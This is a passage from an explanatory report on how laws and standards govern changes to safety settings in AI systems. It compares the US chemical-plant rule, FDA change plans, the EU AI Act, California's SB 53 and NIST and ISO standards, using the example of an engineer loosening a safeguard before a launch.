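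Automatic expiry gives an engineer less reason to claim a false emergency, because she still has to pass an ordinary review to keep her change. But if the launch falls within the 24 hours before the exception expires, she may not need the change for any longer. The second person who approves the exception should therefore come from outside the launch team.

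## Laws and standards that govern changes to AI systems

When a launch is late, a company can waive its own requirement for a second approver from outside the launch team, but it can't waive a law. The laws and standards on changes differ in which changes they apply to, what a company must assess first, whom it must tell, and what it may do in an emergency. The most developed model comes from chemical plants, where a hurried temporary repair led to one of Britain's worst industrial accidents.

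### Flixborough and the US chemical rule

On 27 March 1974, staff at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, found a crack in one of a row of linked reactors that was leaking cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, an account by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes how the company removed the reactor and joined its two neighbours with a bypass pipe so that production could continue. According to Chemistry World, the company did the job without drawings, apparently sketching the layout in chalk on the workshop floor. The works engineer had left earlier that year, and the company had not replaced him, so it had no suitably qualified person to review the design.

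The plant ran with the bypass for two months. On 1 June, after another shutdown, the pipe broke, and the escaping cyclohexane exploded and killed 28 people.

The official inquiry blamed the bypass, but engineers still disagree about what broke it that day. One theory is that water mixed with hot cyclohexane and raised the pressure. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* cites research for HSE that found such mixing could raise the pressure by almost 4 bar. If that theory is right, the pipe had never carried this load before, and two months without trouble were poor evidence that it was safe.

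An earlier makeshift measure may have caused the crack. Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On* recounts the inquiry's finding that staff had dealt with a small leak by spraying cooling water on the outside of the reactor. The water contained nitrates, which can make steel crack.

Few people in 1974 thought of changes as something to manage. In 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made managing them a legal duty for plants that hold listed chemicals above set amounts, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. The rule is paragraph (l) of 29 CFR 1910.119, and its current text is in the eCFR, the US government's online copy of its regulations. A plant's written procedures must address five matters before any change except a "replacement in kind" (a like-for-like swap). The table applies them to the threshold in the running example.

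| What the chemical rule requires | What the engineer would have to write |
|---|---|
| Technical basis for the change | Test results for both thresholds |
| Impact on safety and health | Ten more missed dangerous sessions a day |
| Changes to operating procedures | What reviewers and support staff should do differently |
| Time period | Permanent, or until a stated date |
| Authorisation | Who may accept the additional misses |

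The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts. Paragraph (l) contains no exception for emergencies.

In its nonbinding guidance on the rule, OSHA includes revised computer programs and altered alarms among the changes to manage. OSHA also warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and it advises employers to set and monitor a time limit on them because they tend to become permanent.

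The duty to assess changes can apply to managers as well as engineers. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, says that a large cut to a maintenance budget can trigger it if the cut forces the plant to inspect equipment less often. An AI company under a similar rule might have to assess a decision to shorten testing from two weeks to one.

The rule's main weakness is that employers write their own procedures. They decide who authorises a change, and paragraph (l) does not require that person to be independent of the production schedule. An audit at least every three years checks whether the plant follows its procedures, but it may come long after a bad change.

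### Approving a range of changes in advance

A manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI normally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve specific future changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes the three parts of a plan. One of its hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable.

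- The *description of modifications* states what the manufacturer wants to change. Here, it wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.
- The *modification protocol* states how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and what result counts as a pass. False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of genuine emergencies that the software detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original.
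- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks. In this case, staff would hear fewer false alarms, but the software might miss a patient in danger.

The FDA's example leaves out the numbers, so suppose the original software detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer tests the old and new versions on separate sets of *n* emergencies, and both detect 95%. By the usual statistical convention, the largest loss of sensitivity that the data cannot rule out is about:

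1.96 × √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05/n)

With 200 emergencies in each set, this is 4.3 points, so the new version fails even though it did as well as the old one. With 1,000, it is 1.9 points, and the new version passes. A small, hurried test therefore makes the change less likely to pass. Teams often approve a change if their test finds no significant harm instead, so a small test helps anyone who wants approval.

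In the FDA's example, the manufacturer compares each update with the original device, not the last version. This prevents the gradual drift that Vaughan described, because a manufacturer cannot keep losing 2 points with each update. In the running example, the looser threshold would fail because it would reduce sensitivity from 95% to 85%. A retrained classifier that made fewer mistakes of both kinds could pass.

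A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need new permission. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but cannot use the reference standard in its protocol, so it uses a different one. The company must submit a new application, even though the FDA had already approved the retraining. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is, and the FDA can ask a court to stop sales of a device that departs from its plan.

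This approach works well under deadlines because the manufacturer and the regulator agree on the pass mark before a launch depends on it. It works only for changes the manufacturer can describe in advance. If the retrained alarm could predict emergencies before they began, the manufacturer could not advertise that ability without a new application.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Before sale, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. The European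 Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system as a possible example.

Much therefore depends on which changes the provider planned for. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, but providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own plans, so they could list a wide range of future changes as planned without outside approval.

It is also unclear how small a change can count. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a personnel department that lowers the cut-off score for shortlisting applicants. The department uses a control that the seller provided and changes no code or training data, but the risk may still change. CERRE proposes that official guidance list revised system prompts, reconfigured filters and altered safety thresholds among the changes that may affect compliance. CERRE had input from Microsoft,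 Apple and others, though it states that they bear no responsibility for the paper's contents.

CERRE also describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to sound an alarm. A planned update to the first system may be harmless by itself but cause the second to miss patients in danger. Neither system has had a substantial modification, so the Act's test could fail to catch this kind of interaction, which also made Uber's separate changes dangerous.

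The Act also requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications, and it requires human oversight. People who supervise a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The oversight requirement does little to stop people from overriding safeguards.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into other products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

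The same amendment added a narrower rule that applies from 2 December 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems not designed for this if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards, so the ban is relevant to settings that an engineer can change in minutes.

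### Rules for the most advanced models

Laws on the most capable general-purpose models mostly concern published policies and new releases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that makes a material change to the framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model.

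Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it announced that the standard would apply to Claude Opus 4. Had SB 53 applied then, its thirty-day deadline would have allowed the company to publish its reasons for the change after the launch.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety plans and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

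The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must record how and why they change their safety frameworks. They must also update a model's risk report if something materially undermines the case that its risks are acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish updating the report before they release the change.

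Two general standards cover smaller changes. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes change control, impact analysis and limits on who can make changes. US federal agencies must apply these controls to their more sensitive systems. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI, requires a new risk assessment when someone proposes a significant change.

| Rule | Change that triggers a duty | What to assess first | Whom to tell | Emergencies |
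|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical rule | Anything but a like-for-like replacement | The five matters listed earlier | Affected workers, before start-up | No exception |
| FDA change plans | One that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The tests in the approved plan | Users; the FDA if the change is outside the plan | Makers of the highest-risk devices can make some safety improvements before approval |
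| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Conformity with the Act | An outside assessor, for some systems | Authorities can allow use before assessment, for example to protect life |
| EU code of practice | One that undermines the case for acceptable risk | The changed model's risks | The EU's AI Office | No general exception, though a report can sometimes be up to 15 working days late |
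| California SB 53 | A material change to the framework, or a substantially modified model | Catastrophic risks, as the framework provides | The public | None needed, because no change requires approval |
| NIST SP 800-53 | One to any setting the organisation controls | Effects on security and privacy | Whomever the organisation names | The organisation sets a procedure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A significant one, as the organisation defines it | Risks and effects on people | Whomever the organisation names | Review the effects of unintended changes |

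### A prompt edited the night before a launch

Suppose the engineer leaves the threshold alone but, the night before the launch, deletes the sentence in the system prompt that tells the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the service is an ordinary chatbot, no law in the table clearly requires anyone to check that edit first.

The chemical rule would probably cover the edit if the model helped to run a chlorine plant, because OSHA's guidance includes revised computer programs among the changes the rule covers. The FDA's rules would cover the edit if the model were part of a medical device and the edit could significantly affect patients.

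If this were the system's first launch, the edit would not be a substantial modification under the EU AI Act, even after December 2027, because the definition covers only changes made after a system goes on the market. The provider would still have a problem, because it would be selling a system that no longer matched the one it had assessed. The ban on sexual images could apply if the deleted sentence had been the main protection against them. It is less clear whether the ban would apply if someone deleted such a sentence from a system already on sale, because for providers it covers placing a system on the market or putting it into service.

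The EU code of practice would apply only if the edit undermined the whole case for the model's safety. That is unlikely if a classifier still blocks dangerous requests, but more likely if the company relied on the prompt to block them.

SB 53 could apply indirectly when an engineer changes a safeguard. If the developer's published framework promises that two people will approve every such change, an engineer who makes one alone may put the company in breach of the law. A company that promises only "appropriate controls" would probably not be in breach, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

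NIST's controls fit the case best, if the company has put its prompts under change control. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would have to decide whether the edit was significant. An annual audit might reveal a pattern of such edits, but only if the company had kept records, and possibly many months after the edits were made.

A legislature could close much of this gap by requiring developers to list their safety-relevant settings, get an independent second approval before loosening one, and keep the records for auditors. Officials would not need to review any prompts.

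### The case for lighter duties

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards were late. In the amending regulation, it acknowledges that this delay and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. A company that must prove compliance before the standards are settled may produce a lot of paperwork without improving safety.

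Assessing every change can take a lot of staff time. If a company changes safety-relevant settings 500 times a year and a full assessment takes 40 hours, it needs 20,000 hours a year, or nearly 12 people working full time. If 450 of those changes need only a one-hour check, it needs 2,450 hours, or about one and a half people.

A rule that slows every change can also do harm, because it delays repairs. In the running example, if a better classifier would reduce missed dangerous sessions from five a day to two, a 90-day wait for approval would let through 270 sessions that the better classifier would have stopped.

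Broad definitions can impose legal duties on those who pose little risk. In CERRE's example, personnel staff use a general chatbot to summarise job applications, and a low threshold could make their employer the legal provider of a high-risk system. CERRE also warns that counting every trial with outside users as a release would place heavy burdens on tests that help developers find faults. But it acknowledges that a very generous exemption for testing would weaken the Act.

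These are good arguments for matching the duty to the risk, which existing rules do to some extent. OSHA's guidance allows a checklist and one authorised person's review for a change with minor, well-understood effects, and suggests approval by the operations, maintenance and safety departments for a complex one. EU product rules do not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on parts that a modification does not affect.

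Deciding which changes are minor is difficult. The engineer's new threshold is a single number, and under a deadline she could honestly call it a small adjustment. A rule could avoid relying on her judgement by treating any loosening of a safeguard as major until a test shows otherwise.
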